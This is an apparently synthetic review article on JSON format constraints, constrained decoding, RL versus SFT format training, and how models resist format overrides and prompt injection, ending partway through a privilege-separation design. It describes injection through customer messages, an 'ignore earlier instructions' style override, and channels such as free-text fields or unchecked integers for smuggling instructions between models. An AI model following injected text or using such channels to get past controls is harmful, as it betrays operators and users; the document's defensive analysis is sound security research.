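# Structured-Output Constraints and Jailbreak Resistance in Fine-Tuned Language Models

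## What a format constraint is and what counts as breaking it

Structured output is text from a language model that must follow a machine-readable format so that other software, such as a database or web form, can use it without a person reading it first. The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation that puts each piece of information under a named field. A program that expects JSON will usually fail if the model replies in ordinary prose. People who use such a system, or who write the documents it reads, may try to make the model abandon its format or produce harmful text, and either failure can happen without the other.

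A support desk gives a simple case. A company wants a model to sort the messages its customers send. For each message the model must return a JSON object with a category (billing, technical or account), a priority (low, medium or high) and a one-sentence summary. A customer complains that she paid twice in March, and the model returns:

`{"category": "billing", "priority": "high", "summary": "Customer reports a double charge in March."}`

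The format's schema specifies which fields exist, which ones the answer must contain and what type of value each may hold. In this schema, the category and priority fields are enums, meaning that each accepts only values from a closed list, in this case three. Together the two enums allow nine combinations. The summary is free text and can hold almost anything.

### Three ways to impose a format

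The simplest way to constrain a model's output is a format instruction, in which the developer writes the schema into the prompt and asks for JSON and nothing else. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) measured how often models fail to follow such instructions when nobody is attacking. In August 2026, Verma put questions to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models with the schema in the prompt, checked every reply with a validation library, and sent each failure back to the model with the error message. Of 3,997 attempts, including retries, 1,126 failed, or about 28%. The schemas were demanding, with length caps on text fields and a strict pattern for identifiers, so the figure reflects the schemas as much as the models. Most often, the model wrapped its JSON in the backticks that chat models put around code. Removing the backticks made only 48.0% of those replies valid, because the rest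 had another fault, usually a field that was too long.

A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that it tends to produce the format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that gpt-4-0613 scored under 40% on the company's own test of complex schemas, while a newer model trained to understand schemas scored 93%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of that training, and the newer model still missed 7%. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a paper on a dataset for schema-bound generation, reports that a fine-tuned model without any other constraint reached a schema compliance of 0.919 on a test set of 2,761 prompts, which is high but still leaves failures for the software to catch.

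Constrained decoding doesn't change the model's weights. It restricts the model at each step to tokens (words or pieces of words) that can still lead to a valid output. *Structured and Constrained LLM Output*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning toolkit Ludwig, shows the effect on a harmless task. The prompt asks the model to classify a customer's comment in exactly one word: positive, negative or neutral. The model answers "The sentiment is positive." without a constraint and "positive" with one. When OpenAI added constrained decoding to its trained model, the score on the company's test rose from 93% to 100%. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found a similar effect on five small models and 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and all of them did with either of two constrained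 decoding tools.

Of the three methods, only constrained decoding guarantees valid output. Instruction and fine-tuning make valid output likely, but how likely depends on the model, the schema and the rest of the prompt, including any text an attacker wrote.

In practice, developers combine these methods. Ludwig's constraints work on models with or without fine-tuning. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, a request that switches on constrained decoding also adds a system prompt explaining the expected format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) report in *The Format Tax* that masking tokens without mentioning the format in the prompt produces incoherent text, so developers have a reason to do both. They also tested the instruction and the mask separately on six open-weight models to see which lowers accuracy on reasoning problems. Of 39 combinations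 of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it under the instruction alone and only 3 under the mask alone. An experiment that switches on both therefore cannot show which one changed the model's behaviour, whether it measures reasoning or refusals.

### The decoding rule

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding inserts a filter before the pick. A token keeps its probability, after renormalizing, only if the text so far plus that token is a prefix of some valid output. Every other token gets probability zero. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the rule in two parts. Let h be the prompt and the text so far, p(a | h) the model's own probability for token a, and A(h) the set of tokens after which at least one valid completion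 still exists. Then

q(a | h) = p(a | h) / α(h) if a is in A(h), and 0 otherwise,

where α(h), the "feasible mass", is the sum of p(a | h) over all tokens in A(h).

Suppose the support-desk model has written the opening brace, the field name "category" and a quotation mark. Only tokens that begin one of the three permitted categories are now legal. Suppose the customer's message has led the model to put 0.80 of its probability on illegal tokens, 0.10 on "billing", 0.06 on "technical" and 0.04 on "account". The feasible mass is the sum of the last three, 0.20. Dividing each of them by 0.20 gives the categories probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the illegal tokens get a probability of zero.

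The filter preserves the ratios between the probabilities of legal tokens but discards the model's other preferences. Reddy and colleagues measure the change at each step as log(1/α), where α is the feasible mass. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the filtered distribution and the original one, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. In the example it is log 5, or about 1.6, and the expected divergences of the steps add up over a whole output. Reddy and colleagues are concerned about accuracy, because a low feasible mass pushes the model towards answers that are well formed but wrong. A low feasible mass also matters for attacks. A hostile message that reduces it to 0.001 still cannot produce an invalid token, but the choice among the three categories then depends on whatever slight preferences the model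 has left.

The filter barely changes what the model writes inside the summary field. After the opening quotation mark, nearly every token can legally continue a free string, so the feasible mass is close to 1.

The software first compiles the schema so that it can determine which tokens are allowed. OpenAI compiles it into a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that can describe structures nested to any depth, and consults the grammar after each token. Other tools use a finite-state machine, which is simpler but cannot in general express a structure that contains copies of itself.

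The guarantee can fail when output length is limited, because the rule requires only that some valid completion exist, however long. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that a model could keep opening braces, each one legal, until it reaches the limit and leaves an invalid fragment. They propose a stricter filter that allows only tokens from which the model can still complete a valid output within the limit.

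OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only a subset of the JSON Schema language, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents. Anthropic's service, for example, does not enforce minimum and maximum values or string lengths. Most of its helper libraries move such limits into the field's description, where the model reads them as text, and some check the answer afterwards. For those limits, the developer relies on a format instruction. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model may also change the capitalization of an enum value, and refusals are exempt from the schema because they take precedence over it.

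These gaps may explain an odd result in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026). Its main test put the schema in the prompt, and a side test on 115 items also passed the schema to the provider for enforcement. With enforcement, validity rose for two models, from 86.0% to 95.6% and from 77.3% to 86.9%, but fell for GPT-5.4 from 86.9% to 80.8%. A filter that followed the formula exactly, with enough tokens to finish, would have given 100% each time. A provider's "constrained" label therefore guarantees less than the mathematical definition does, and anyone measuring attacks on a commercial service has to check whether the outputs are valid rather than assume it.

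### How training changes the model

Fine-tuning covers several methods, and the claims about attack resistance depend on how they differ.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers. For the support desk, the developer collects a few thousand customer messages, writes the correct JSON object for each and adjusts the model's weights to make every token of those objects more probable. The training data contains only good answers, so it has no examples of a chatty paragraph marked as a mistake.

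Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights to favour one answer over the other. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on the pairs without a separate scoring model. The preferred answer can be a valid object and the rejected answer a malformed one. The pairs usually exist before training starts, so they may not include the mistakes the model makes later.

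In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. For a format, the rule can be as simple as a JSON parser, and Hu and Wu (2025) build their reward around one in *RL-Struct*. A common variant of RL is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) lists among the methods for strict schema adherence. Suppose the model writes eight answers to one customer message. Six parse and score 1, and two fail to parse and score 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.75, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The valid answers get about +0.58 and the malformed ones about −1.73, so training makes the valid answers more likely and the malformed ones less likely. If all eight parse, all eight values are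 zero and the message provides no further training signal about format. What RL can teach the model about hostile messages therefore depends on whether the training set contains messages on which it still fails.

Developers usually add a KL penalty to RL to keep the model's output distribution close to that of a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before RL began. Training then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number the developer sets. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour, including its refusals and its bad habits, and gives the score less influence.

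### Refusals, attacks and how to count them

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request, usually because its developer trained it to decline such requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Some papers also call it a jailbreak when a hostile instruction only makes the model leave its assigned format. "Format override" is a better term for that, since the model may produce nothing harmful.

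Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as a retrieved document, that the model treats as an instruction. At the support desk, every customer message is an untrusted source. The company wants the model to classify the message, but the message may contain an instruction to abandon the JSON format and write something else. The term describes how an instruction reaches the model, and the instruction may be meant to produce a format override, harmful content or both.

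One defence is the instruction hierarchy, a rule that system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text returned by tools. The company puts the format in the system prompt, so the model should keep to it even if a customer asks for prose. But the model learns this rule in training, which makes obedience likely but not guaranteed. The customer's message also carries more authority if the software places it in a user turn rather than a tool result, although the company regards it as data in either case.

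The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a parser, a trained classifier, a second language model or a person, and its criteria strongly affect the ASR. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its model judge written rules for borderline answers. A vague deflection counts as a refusal, as does an on-topic answer without the usable specifics. A disclaimer followed by the requested harmful material counts as compliance. A judge with a stricter definition of refusal could report a higher ASR for the same answers.

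### Four outcomes

Format and harm are separate properties of an output, which gives four combinations. For the support desk they look like this.

| Format | Content | What the model returns | Validity check | Harm classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Harmless | The billing object shown above | Pass | Pass |
| Kept | Harmful | An object with a legal category and priority, and a summary that abuses the customer | Pass | Fail |
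| Broken | Harmless | "This one is about billing", or a refusal in plain text | Fail | Pass |
| Broken | Harmful | Abuse of the customer in plain prose, with no JSON | Fail | Fail |

Distinguishing all four rows takes both a validity check and a harm classifier. The validity check passes both the polite summary and the abusive one, because the schema requires a string and both are strings. The harm classifier passes both the proper object and the loose remark about billing, though the remark will crash the company's software.

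Work on accuracy has already found the same split between format and content. Chavan scores schema validity and content correctness separately. In one of his examples, a small model under constrained decoding had to search the web and send an email. It made both calls with every parameter present and got a full function-call score, even though the email's body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Wrong values are different from harmful ones, but schema validation detects neither when the field is free text.

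The plain-text refusal in the table is hard to classify. If a customer's message asks for something dangerous and the model declines in a sentence of English, the response passes the harm classifier but fails to parse. It breaks the schema, yet it is also what the developer's safety training aimed for. Commercial services handle this by signaling refusals separately. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, explains that a refusal need not follow the schema and therefore arrives in a separate field, which software can check before reading the answer. Anthropic marks such a response with a special stop reason. A developer who runs constrained decoding on a private server has no such signal if the schema makes no provision for declining. The model can still write in the summary field that it will not help, which is valid and harmless, but it must also choose a category and a priority for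 the request it has declined.

Researchers do not agree on how to record refusals and malformed output. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, groups empty replies, unparseable JSON and refusals as "invalid/refused". *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as graders, counts verdicts, refusals and malformed output separately, because a model that declines to judge has not given a conflicting judgment. Separate counts are better for studying attacks, as an invented example shows. Of the replies to 100 hostile messages to the support desk, 10 are valid JSON with harmful text, 5 are harmful prose and 30 are harmless text outside the format, including 18 refusals. A parser that counts every format break as a successful attack gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 35%, or 17% if it sets refusals aside. A harm classifier gives 15%.

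A count of broken formats also needs a baseline. In Verma's study, more than a quarter of attempts failed validation without any attack, and about half of the replies wrapped in backticks would have passed a more lenient parser. A broken output is evidence of a format override only if the same model, schema and parser break less often without the hostile instruction.

There are three competing views on how format constraints affect security. The first is that training can make the format hold, so a model whose malformed answers scored low in training will keep producing JSON even when a hostile message tells it to stop. The second is that a narrow format blocks harm, because an answer limited to a few permitted values has no room for dangerous text. The third opposes both and holds that format constraints weaken refusal, because a model that has to fill in every field is less likely to refuse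 a request it would have refused in ordinary conversation.

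## The case that training against malformed output makes a model harder to override

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows a model only correct outputs, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) also makes the model's own malformed outputs less likely. A model that has repeatedly lost reward for producing invalid JSON might therefore keep to JSON even when a hostile message tells it to stop. Hu and Wu write in *RL-Struct* (December 2025) that their RL-trained model is "significantly more resistant" than SFT models to prompts asking for raw text, because RL penalized non-JSON outputs. They add that such prompts still sometimes work.

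### Why a model's own mistakes might matter

SFT scores an answer one token at a time. Suppose a correct recipe object is 400 tokens long and the model tends to omit one closing brace. The training loss averages over all the tokens, so the brace gets 1/400 of the weight, although no program can read the object without it. A parser-based RL reward scores the whole object, so an object missing one brace gets none of the validity reward. Hu and Wu argue that the usual SFT loss may give too little weight to such small syntactic errors.

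SFT also trains the model only to continue output that is already correct, so if the model opens with "Here is your recipe", the training data has no example of what should follow. In RL the model sometimes writes that opening, and the low score makes it less likely. An attacker who asks for prose is trying to get the same opening.

Training against malformed output could make a model harder to override even if the training data contains no hostile messages. Suppose an SFT model opens an ordinary answer with prose 5% of the time and an RL model does so 0.5% of the time. If a hostile message multiplies the odds of prose by 50 in both models, the SFT model will open with prose about 72% of the time and the RL model about 20%. On these invented numbers, ordinary training has made the attack less likely to succeed. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the message affects both models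 equally, which only an experiment could establish.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how penalizing a token changes the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities. When training penalizes a sampled token whose probability is p, that token's logit falls in proportion to p(1 − p). Every other token's logit rises in proportion to p times that token's probability.

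For example, a recipe model might begin its answer with an opening brace 60% of the time, with "Here" 30% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. If it samples "Here" and training penalizes the result, the logit of "Here" falls by 0.21 in relative terms. The brace gains 0.18 and "Sure" gains only 0.03, because the model already favoured the brace.

Zhu and colleagues then trained models on mathematics problems using penalties alone. With this training, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, solved 94.0% of the problems in a standard test on a single attempt, compared with 93.9% after RL with both rewards and penalties. Training only on the model's correct answers did not improve it. This is good evidence that penalties can produce much of the benefit of RL, although the task was mathematics and the experiment did not involve attacks on the model.

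The same equations also weaken the contrast with SFT. Raising the probability of the brace lowers the probabilities of "Here" and "Sure", since the total is fixed. SFT therefore makes malformed openings less likely, even though it never samples one. Its disadvantages are that a fatal error in one token carries little weight and that the model is not trained on what follows its own mistakes.

### How RL-Struct scores an output

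Hu and Wu trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON. In the system prompt, they told the model to output only an object with two fields, "reasoning" and "answer". The reward for each output is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it checks | Value | Weight in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the output parses as JSON | 1 or 0 | 1.0 |
| Required keys | Whether every required field name is present | 1 or 0 | 1.0 |
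| Format | Whether Markdown and JSON markers are present | 0.5 for the first, 0.3 for the second | 0.5 |
| Correctness | Overlap with a reference recipe, as an F1 score | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Length | Whether the output is too short or too long | −0.1 if so, otherwise 0 | 0.1 |

Hu and Wu set the validity weight at 1.0 and give validity and required keys more weight than the other terms, as the example does. The format term oddly rewards the Markdown that the system prompt forbids. With these weights, putting the object inside a Markdown code block gains at most 0.4 but loses the 1.0 for validity unless the software removes the code-block markers before parsing.

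Hu and Wu train with GRPO, which they call "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization". The paper they cite for it, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced it as Group Relative Policy Optimization. An output's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose the model writes four outputs for one recipe request. Three are valid objects with both fields and an F1 score of 0.6, so each scores 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.3. The fourth is raw text with an F1 score of 0.3, so it scores 0.15. The average is 1.76 and the standard deviation is 0.93. The valid outputs get an advantage of about +0.58 each, and the raw text gets about −1.73.

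The raw text ends up with a negative advantage even though its reward was positive. Invalid JSON earns zero for validity, never less, so it is penalized only relative to better outputs in the same group. Other researchers use explicit penalties, such as the reward term in *Video-FLAIR* (2026) that gives −2.0 to an output in an invalid format. In the recipe example, however, changing the raw text's score from 0.15 to −2.0 would leave all four advantages unchanged, because the larger gap between scores increases the standard deviation in proportion. When a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend on how many outputs have each score, not on the size of the gap.

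A group with equal scores provides no signal, whether its outputs are all good or all bad. A group of raw-text outputs with unequal scores can even produce a signal in the wrong direction. Suppose a prompt makes the model write four raw-text recipes with F1 scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. Their rewards are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25, and the best one gets an advantage of +1.41. Training then makes that output more likely, although it breaks the format. GRPO can favour JSON on a given prompt only if the model produces JSON at least once in response to it.

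### What the experiment measured

Hu and Wu trained for 250 steps on a public recipe dataset, with one prompt per step and six outputs per prompt, or 1,500 outputs in total. They used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05. They compared the result with three other ways of getting JSON from Qwen3-4B. One used DPO on synthetic pairs, each with a valid and an invalid object, and another used Outlines, a constrained decoding tool.

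| Method | Structural accuracy | JSON validity | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.4% | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| DPO | 82.5% | 88.4% | 82.0% |
| RL-Struct | 89.7% | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Constrained decoding | 99.8% | 100.0% | 79.5% |

Hu and Wu give no margins of error in the table and do not state how many recipes were in the test. Constrained decoding kept the format best, but they report that it took up to six times as long. They argue for RL on the grounds that it comes closer to that reliability than SFT does, without slowing the model down.

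Structural accuracy is a less strict measure than JSON validity. When Hu and Wu removed the validity reward, the model scored 85.2% on structural accuracy, but only 68.3% of its outputs parsed as JSON. At least 16.9% of the outputs therefore counted as structurally accurate without being valid JSON. JSON validity better shows whether a model has kept its format, and on that measure RL leads SFT by 20.0 points.

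The same experiment supports the idea that the model learns what the reward measures. Without the validity reward, JSON validity fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. Without the reward for required keys, 90.5% of outputs still parsed, but structural accuracy fell to 45.6% because fields were missing.

Structural accuracy also rose with group size, from 78.5% with two outputs per prompt to 85.2% with four, 89.7% with six and 90.1% with eight. Hu and Wu attribute this to a better estimate of the average reward. A larger group is also more likely to contain both valid and malformed outputs. If the model fails on 10% of its attempts, a group of two contains both kinds 18% of the time and a group of six 47% of the time. The results fit the argument from exploration but don't prove it, because larger groups also mean more training data.

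The DPO result suggests that exploration adds less than the argument implies. DPO also penalizes malformed output, but only in prepared examples. DPO raised JSON validity by 16.3 points over SFT, and RL added another 3.7. If these figures hold up, DPO achieved more than four-fifths of RL's gain over SFT without exploration. Hu and Wu suggest that DPO is worse at finding valid structures, but they did not isolate this cause experimentally, and DPO and RL also used different training signals for content.

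The SFT baseline may be unusually weak. *RSAT* (2026), which trains small models to answer questions about tables in JSON, reports about 99% format success after SFT alone. It then uses GRPO to improve faithfulness, since only about 22% of the answers were faithful to the cells they cited. In *STAGE* (2026), with the same base model and training settings, SFT on three existing datasets lowered schema validity by 6.8, 16.2 and 47.9 points, while SFT on the paper's own dataset raised it by 7.1. Neither paper used Hu and Wu's recipe task, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they do show that one SFT run at 72.1% cannot represent SFT in general.

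### The evidence on hostile prompts

None of these results involves an attack. The robustness claim is an unquantified observation in a short discussion of safety near the end of *RL-Struct*. Hu and Wu give one example of a hostile prompt, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and write raw text. They do not describe a set of such prompts, give the number of attempts or report a success rate for either model. The appendices contain no adversarial test either.

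On ordinary requests, 27.9% of the SFT model's outputs fail to parse, compared with 7.9% of the RL model's. Someone who tried a few hostile prompts on each would therefore probably see the SFT model break JSON more often, even if the hostile wording had no effect. That observation would be accurate but could be misleading. A fair test would compare how much each model's failure rate rises above its own baseline.

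Hu and Wu call these attacks "jailbreaks", but their example is a format override, so their claim is not evidence about whether RL makes the model refuse dangerous requests. They say that when the model fails, it tends to omit something like a closing brace rather than produce dangerous content, but they give no counts for that either. The grading model checked for dangerous cooking instructions, among other things, but the paper reports only a combined content score.

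The training prompts that Hu and Wu describe are ordinary recipe requests, so the low scores went to mistakes the model makes when nothing conflicts with the request for JSON, such as an unclosed bracket or an invented field. *RL-Struct* does not include RL on conflicting instructions, so the model never had to choose between a system prompt that requires JSON and a user who asks for prose.

Learning from ordinary mistakes also slows as the model improves. Once it fails on only 1% of attempts, a group of six contains a malformed output about 6% of the time. In the other groups, the rewards may still differ in correctness, but those differences train the model to write better recipes rather than to follow the format more reliably. Hu and Wu's training curves show this shift, with validity rising quickly in the first 100 steps and the remaining 150 mainly improving content. Most of the format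 learning therefore came from about 600 outputs.

The kind of mistake may also matter. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) finds that plausible but wrong outputs are much more effective in training than other negative examples. For a recipe request, a plausible mistake is an object that lacks one brace. A full answer in prose is a different kind of mistake, so a model might become very good at closing braces without becoming much better at refusing to write prose.

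Adding hostile messages to the training data would not automatically solve the problem. Suppose a hostile message changes the model's opening probabilities to 2% for the brace, 60% for "Here" and 38% for "Sure". By Zhu and colleagues' equations, penalizing "Here" raises the logit of "Sure" by 0.228 and that of the brace by only 0.012, so the penalty mostly replaces one prose opening with another. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar limit in experiments on reasoning. Penalties alone worked well when a model was already strong in the domain. When it was not, they brought no noticeable improvement, and rewarding correct answers worked better.

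It is also unclear how far the training in *RL-Struct* generalizes. On two other tasks, Hu and Wu report 85.4% structural accuracy on mathematics problems in JSON, against 58.2% for SFT, and 91.2% on function calls. They describe this as effective transfer to unseen schemas, but write in their limitations section that the model needs retraining or adaptation for unseen structures. If a new schema can require retraining, resistance to hostile messages that never appeared in training needs to be tested separately.

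### Whether the penalty has to come from RL

Several supervised methods penalize bad output, and the practice predates the use of RL for JSON. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) discusses unlikelihood training, which reduces repetition by treating words already in the text as negative examples. The paper also classifies DPO as a supervised loss.

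*NFT* (2025) trains on a model's own wrong answers with a supervised objective. If a share r of the model's answers is right, its overall distribution equals r times the distribution of right answers plus (1 − r) times the distribution of wrong ones. The overall distribution is known and r can be estimated from samples, so learning the distribution of wrong answers also determines the distribution of right ones. The same idea could apply to valid and malformed JSON, so evidence that penalizing malformed output helps would not show that a developer needs RL.

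*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares the two approaches more carefully. The base model was again from the Qwen3-4B family, and the task was to solve counting problems with a single integer as the answer. The two methods were GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes many answers and then trains on the correct ones as in SFT. Both used the same prompts and answer checker, but only the supervised method had its settings tuned. GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher on test problems, depending on the set of training prompts.

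Part of that lead came from fresh samples. The supervised method recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points when Chaudhry let it draw new answers from the improved model in three rounds. The rest may come from learning on failures, sampling at each of GRPO's 300 steps, or both. GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 problems, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%.

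Chaudhry also ran GRPO once with a reward that ignored correctness and depended only on stating an explicit final answer within the length limit. The share of sampled outputs with an answer line rose from 77% to 99%, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. After rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the share with an answer line was 82% to 85%, but the comparison is not fair because that method had selected its examples for correct numbers, not format. The GRPO result does show that RL can make a simple format almost universal on ordinary prompts.

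### Other work that rewards format

No independent replication of Hu and Wu's robustness claim appears to have been published by October 2026. There is more support for their general finding that RL can improve format compliance. *Learning to Generate Structured Output* (2025) used about 40,000 JSON schemas and a detailed schema validator as the source of reward, and reports significant improvements in JSON generation. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* lists GRPO work by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) that also improved smaller models' adherence to schemas. In *SCOPE and SCION* (2026), JSON validity is one of several rewards for a model that builds schemas from text. These papers concern a model's ability to produce a requested format, not its ability to keep that format when given a contrary instruction.

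The word "robustness" can obscure this difference. In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) trained models to format documents in Markdown, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and report that RL added robustness to challenging instructions. These instructions were challenging because they required difficult formatting, such as deeply nested lists, and they were not hostile. The structural reward came from comparing summaries of the output and of a reference document, not from a parser, so it could give a high score to a document with broken Markdown.

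Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, used RL to train models on requests with several constraints, including format, length and style. Early in training, a model may never satisfy all of them, and it can't learn if every output scores zero. They therefore took failed outputs, deleted the unmet constraints from the requests, and rewarded the outputs as successes for the shorter requests. They tested the trained models on seven instruction-following benchmarks and three reasoning benchmarks, none of which was built around attempts to override a format.

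Their method can reward the kind of output that RL-Struct penalizes. Suppose a model answers in prose, ignoring a demand for JSON but meeting every other constraint. That answer earns no reward under the original request but full reward under the version without the demand. The model learns to use JSON only when the request calls for it. That is useful for a general assistant, but it leaves open what the model should do when the system prompt demands JSON and the user's message withdraws the demand. A model that has learned to follow the request closely might treat a hostile message withdrawing the demand as the latest version of the request.

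## The case that a narrow output format blocks harmful content

A model that never leaves its format can still do damage if harmful text fits inside it. The argument for narrow formats is that they can leave no room for such text. Suppose the support desk now uses two models. A sorting model reads each customer's message and fills in the JSON object. A refund model, which can issue refunds and send emails, reads only that object. Even if the sorting model fully follows an instruction hidden in a customer's message, it can pass on only what the schema permits. If the schema allows only a few fixed values, the attacker can send almost no information to the refund model.

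The argument is that a narrow output format limits what an attacker can do even if they control the sorting model. Training alone does not guarantee valid output, so either constrained decoding or a check that discards invalid answers must enforce the schema.

### How much an output can carry

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a schema permits N different outputs, each output carries at most log₂ N bits. No attacker's message can raise this limit, because it depends only on N.

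The support desk might use these four fields:

| Field | Permitted values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person should read the message | 2 | 1 bit |
| Team: billing, technical, account or security | 4 | 2 bits |
| Urgency, a whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 bits |
| Summary, 200 characters of plain text | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits |

The last row assumes the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, at 6.57 bits each. The other three fields together allow 2 × 4 × 101 = 808 combinations, or 9.66 bits. The summary raises the total to about 1,324 bits and accounts for more than 99% of it. A developer who narrows three fields but leaves one as free text therefore leaves the attacker nearly all of the original capacity. Most 200-character strings are gibberish, but the attacker needs only one that the refund model treats as an instruction, and 200 characters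 is enough for a sentence or two.

Many real schemas offer no protection of this kind. Both fields of Hu and Wu's recipe format, for instance, hold free text.

Free text can also get through by accident. If the schema lets the model add undeclared fields, the names of those fields are free text. If the software tells the refund model that an answer failed validation and quotes the answer, the refund model receives the attacker's words. The urgency field is limited to 6.66 bits only if its range is checked. Anthropic's service does not enforce minimum and maximum values, so the developer has to check the number afterwards. Without that check, the field may accept integers of any length, and a long enough integer can encode any text.

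### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The two-model arrangement comes from Willison's (2023) blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Willison wanted an email assistant that could act on a user's behalf without following instructions hidden in the emails it read. His design has a privileged model, which can use tools but reads only trusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

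Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a variable name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize that variable. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the resulting summary under another name, and reports only that the summary exists. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display the summary. The privileged model has access to the tools but never receives the text of the email or the summary, so an instruction in the email never reaches it.

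Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that the output is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. The later work on output types extends this exception.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A malicious email could also shape the summary to persuade the user to copy private data to a website.

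*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies a narrow output format to whole collections of documents. In its example, an assistant must find this month's invoices on a computer and email them to the accounting department. If the assistant reads every file directly, instructions in one malicious file can make it send other files to the attacker. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and returns only a boolean for whether it is an invoice. Another model then emails the files marked true. An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could also get a file sent to accounting by supplying a real invoice.

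Each file contributes at most one bit, and because a separate model reads each one, no file can affect the verdict on another. An attacker who controls three of 500 files therefore controls at most three bits. This limit holds only if the boolean is the only thing passed on. In a related example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the attacker can also choose filenames. If the controller listed the matching files by name to the model that writes the email, those names would be another free-text field.

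The same paper proposes a less strict design for coding assistants, in which a quarantined model converts untrusted documentation into a formal description with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post named after the paper, doubts that this is safe, because an attacker could invent a method name that reads as a destructive command. The length cap rules out most of what an attacker could otherwise write, but a 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can still carry about 179 bits, which is enough for a short command.

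*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) makes the capacity argument explicit. It describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records its type. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from least to most: booleans, enums and strings. A developer can then write a policy that lets an untrusted boolean influence an important action, because it carries at most one bit, but bars untrusted strings from doing so.

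For example, a user may ask the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The model that plans the work doesn't read the emails. An isolated model reads them and gives the planning model a boolean indicating whether there is a request. If there is, the isolated model also extracts the date and participants, which go into the calendar tool as a variable that the planning model never reads.

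On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks, a basic agent allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES with its policies switched on allowed none, after a manual review discounted three that the benchmark had counted. But the tested version did not include constrained decoding, because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it. The result is good evidence for tracking untrusted data and withholding it from the planning model, but it does not show whether narrow types stop attacks.

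### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested narrow types in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In their method, the quarantined model can send the privileged model only integers, floating-point numbers, booleans and enums whose options the developer has vetted. It can group several of these values in an object or a list, which they call a handoff. They use the model provider's structured-output feature to enforce the handoff's schema. Free text never reaches the privileged model, although the quarantined model can store it in a variable of the kind Willison described.

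Their bug-fixing agent shows how the parts fit together:

1. The quarantined model reads a bug report, which anyone may have written, along with a read-only copy of the code. It can search the code but cannot change it.
2. It returns the index number of the file that contains the bug and a list of line numbers.
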